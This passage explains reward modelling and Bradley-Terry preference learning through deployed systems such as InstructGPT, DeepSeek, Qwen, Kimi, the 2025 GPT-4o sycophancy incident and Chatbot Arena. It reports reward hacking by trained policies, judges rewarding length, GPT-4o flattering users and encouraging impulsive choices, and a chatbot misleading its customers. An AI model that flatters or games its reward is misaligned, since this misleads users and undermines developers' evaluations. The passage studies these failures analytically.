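Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors don't harm policy training and may even help it. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found so important.

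Newer benchmarks for particular uses face the same difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences. The rank correlation between its results and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would be perfect. These correlations are low, though higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 of two older personalised benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, checks its predictions against best-of-16 sampling, but it scores the chosen responses by their similarity to reference texts, which is weak evidence of whether they would help a client.

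Checking generative judges' reasoning as well as their verdicts may help predict how well the policies they train will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges whose accuracy on one benchmark fell between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also required sound reasons for the verdict had a correlation of 0.95. A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and a policy trained on that judge's verdicts can learn to exploit this.

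## Reports from deployed systems

A product release usually combines new data, new rewards and many smaller training changes, and developers rarely report what each change contributed. Readers can therefore learn more from developers' documents about which reward models they use than about how well the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce training data and judge the results. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

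Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

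Judges who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did. To test the reward model in the same way, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out.

The reward model's 72.4% accuracy is hard to judge because the contractors' 73% agreement with one another has several possible explanations. If every pair split people 84 to 16, a perfect predictor would match 84% of choices, and the reward model would fall well short of that. If people always agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect predictor would match only 73% of choices, and the reward model would come close to that limit.

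The contractors put helpfulness first when they supplied training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. InstructGPT did well despite this change in criterion. Judges preferred it to a model trained only on human-written demonstrations, so the comparisons helped. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't report results for a reward model trained on the same rankings with a different loss, so we can't tell how much the Bradley-Terry loss mattered.

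### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Several recent technical reports describe a smaller role for reward models trained on comparisons. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers use the result of the check as the reward. This reward measures correctness rather than preference, so it requires no model of human choice.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained with rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic and a learned reward model for helpfulness on other requests. The team trained this reward model with a pairwise loss on 66,000 pairs, using an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to judge them. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than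 1. The team also made chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn a preference for length.

These steps make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the close pairs, on which judges disagree. A Bradley-Terry model learns small score gaps from such pairs, so a model trained without them will tend to exaggerate the gaps between similar responses. Its scores may still rank responses well, but we shouldn't read the gaps as the log-odds of a person's choice.

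DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. Its stated reason is that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking", which is another name for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

During the last phase of development, which included this stage, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Its mathematics scores rose by only about two points. The preference rewards probably contributed to the larger gains, but the team introduced general instruction data at the same time. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard also use language models as judges, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain may reflect qualities that AI judges score highly.

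Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward for general tasks. Rules check properties such as an answer's format, and the report describes well-designed rules as "preventing issues like reward hacking". For some prompts, a language model scores the response against a reference answer. For prompts without one, a reward model trained on human preference data gives a single score. The report says this reward model can handle a broader range of requests and makes responses more engaging and helpful, but its description of the model does not name the training loss.

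According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI replaced the separate reward model with the policy itself. The model compares pairs of its own responses and ranks them using rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Some rubrics describe the assistant's basic values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write others for particular kinds of request. Human preferences still enter through the rubrics and through the preference datasets first used to train the model as a judge. During training, Moonshot keeps updating the judge using tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to make its judgements on subjective tasks more reliable too.

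The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends this approach to coding, search and other tasks that involve many steps. Generative reward models assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, in addition to any checkable result. These models use several alternative rubrics "to mitigate reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal". Of the reasons these developers give, this comes closest to an objection to relying on one learned score, but it concerns how a policy exploits the score, not whether people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model.

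DeepSeek has since dropped scalar reward models because, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they require "extensive human annotation". For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek now uses rubrics and a generative reward model, and the policy again acts as its own judge. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The report says this gives better performance with few human labels, but offers no figures with that claim. The release also changed how DeepSeek merges its specialist models, so its benchmark results can't isolate the effect of the new reward.

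| System | Answers that can be checked | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Rules | Scalar reward model trained on pairs judged by AI |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | Rules, or an AI judge with a reference answer | Scalar reward model trained on human preference data |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Rules and software tests | The policy compares its own responses in pairs, using rubrics |
| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | Rules | Generative reward models with several rubrics |
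| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Rules and software tests | The policy acts as a generative reward model, using rubrics |

When a policy judges its own outputs, the policy and the judge share the same knowledge, which avoids one weakness of small reward models. But if the policy has learned a falsehood, it may reward outputs that repeat it. Training on checkable tasks can correct some of these errors, though probably fewer on subjects where nobody can check the answer.

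Generative judges also give the training algorithm a single reward per response. Rubric writers can state that accuracy matters more than charm, whereas a Bradley-Terry model has to learn this from choices. But if users disagree about that priority, whose view counts depends on the people who write the rubric or the model that applies it.

### Combining several rewards

For each prompt, Kimi K2 generates several responses and minimises

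loss = average over responses of [ r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) ]²

Here r̄(x) is the average reward of the responses to that prompt, π_old is the policy that generated them, and τ limits how far the policy moves. The loss raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. If a reward model adds 5 to every score for a prompt, the average also rises by 5 and the difference stays the same. The constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt therefore has no effect on this loss.

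The scale of the scores still matters, especially when a developer adds several rewards together. DeepSeek-R1, for example, also received a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which is always between 0 and 1. If one response scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness but is entirely in the wrong language, a response entirely in the intended language gets the higher total reward. If training multiplies all the helpfulness scores by four, the gap grows to 2 and the policy learns to favor the wrong-language response, although the order of the helpfulness scores hasn't changed.

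### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a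 broad effect.

A small calculation shows how a modest change in weights can have such a large effect. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the feedback reward puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The combined reward is

reward = primary reward + w × feedback reward

The honest answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one when w is 0.4, and 0.2 lower when w is 0.6. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and the KL weight λ is 0.1, the best policy writes the flattering answer 12% of the time when w is 0.4 and 88% of the time when w is 0.6. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

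OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed signals.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

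OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in the trial, whether or not its answers were good for people.

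The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even if user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

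The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is strong evidence about the signal OpenAI collected. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, immediate feedback similarly rewarded a chatbot that misled its customers.

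This case is much weaker evidence about the Bradley-Terry loss. A thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, and OpenAI doesn't say how it turned these ratings into a reward. It also doesn't say how it trained the primary reward, which may not have used a Bradley-Terry model. If the primary reward did come from comparisons, the case would count slightly in favour of such models, because that reward had limited the flattery. Changing the loss wouldn't have corrected feedback that favoured agreeable answers.

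### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, uses the Bradley-Terry model in public to rank AI systems. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Fang and colleagues explain that the items receiving scores here are the language models themselves. A reward model scores a particular response, while Chatbot Arena fits one score to everything a language model writes:

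P(model A's answer beats model B's) = sigmoid(u_A − u_B)

The score u summarises how well a model does across the site's prompts. This is close to the classical use of the Bradley-Terry model, with a fixed list of items and many votes for each pair. A new model therefore can't get a rating until people have voted on its answers.

The published ratings use the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of u is therefore about 174 points. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4%.

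Because a model has one score for all prompts, its rating depends on what visitors ask. Suppose model A wins 80% of votes against model B on coding questions but only 30% on creative writing. If visitors ask for both equally often, A wins 55% of the votes and ranks higher. If only 30% of the prompts are about coding, A wins 45% and ranks lower, even though neither model has changed. A programmer can't tell from either ranking which model to use. Pooling prompts can also produce cycles, although Xing found only a small misfit in the site's votes.

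### Adjusting for style

Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers. Chatbot Arena's style adjustment adds these features to the model, so that they no longer have to be part of the language model's score. With one feature s, such as length, the formula becomes

P(A's answer beats B's) = sigmoid( u_A − u_B + v · (s_A − s_B) )

Fitting the model estimates v, the effect of the feature, together with the scores. Fang and colleagues describe this as a general extension of the Bradley-Terry model, one that sports analysts also use to account for home advantage.

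Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, each of A's answers is one unit longer than B's, and v is 0.3. The unadjusted gap in u is 0.58. Subtracting 0.3 for length leaves 0.28, so A would win 57% of votes if the answers were equally long. A's lead falls from 100 points to 48.

Votes on these two models alone couldn't determine v. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer, the votes would determine only the sum of the score gap and v, and any split of that sum would fit equally well. Estimating v requires votes in which the difference in length varies.

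As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, extra length may be useful rather than padding. If better models tend to explain more, the adjustment may remove part of their real advantage. The adjusted rating is best read as a prediction of how models would compare if their answers matched on the measured style features, not as a rating of quality with all bias removed.

### Close ranks and selective submission

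A narrow lead can depend on very few votes. Suppose two models have 10,000 votes against each other, and one leads by 3 points on the chess scale. The leader has won about 5,043 votes and its rival 4,957. If 44 of the leader's votes, 0.44% of the total, had gone to its rival, the order would have reversed. The standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce such a lead. Votes involving other models would change the exact figures, but a lead about as large as its standard error is weak evidence of a real difference.

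A statistical error estimate assumes that the votes are a fair sample, so it doesn't account for coordinated voting or a shift in who visits. A small group that can recognise a model's answers could change a close ranking by always voting for that model.

Developers could also gain by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, whereas the average error would be zero if only one version were tested. New votes on the selected version would remove this advantage if the new rating replaced the old one.

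If the versions really differ, choosing among them can also select for whatever Arena voters like, including flattery or attractive formatting. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the voters acting as the reward model. Fresh votes from similar voters wouldn't correct this, because the selected version would be better at winning their votes. One would have to compare its rating with other evidence, such as checkable tasks or how well people do after following its advice.
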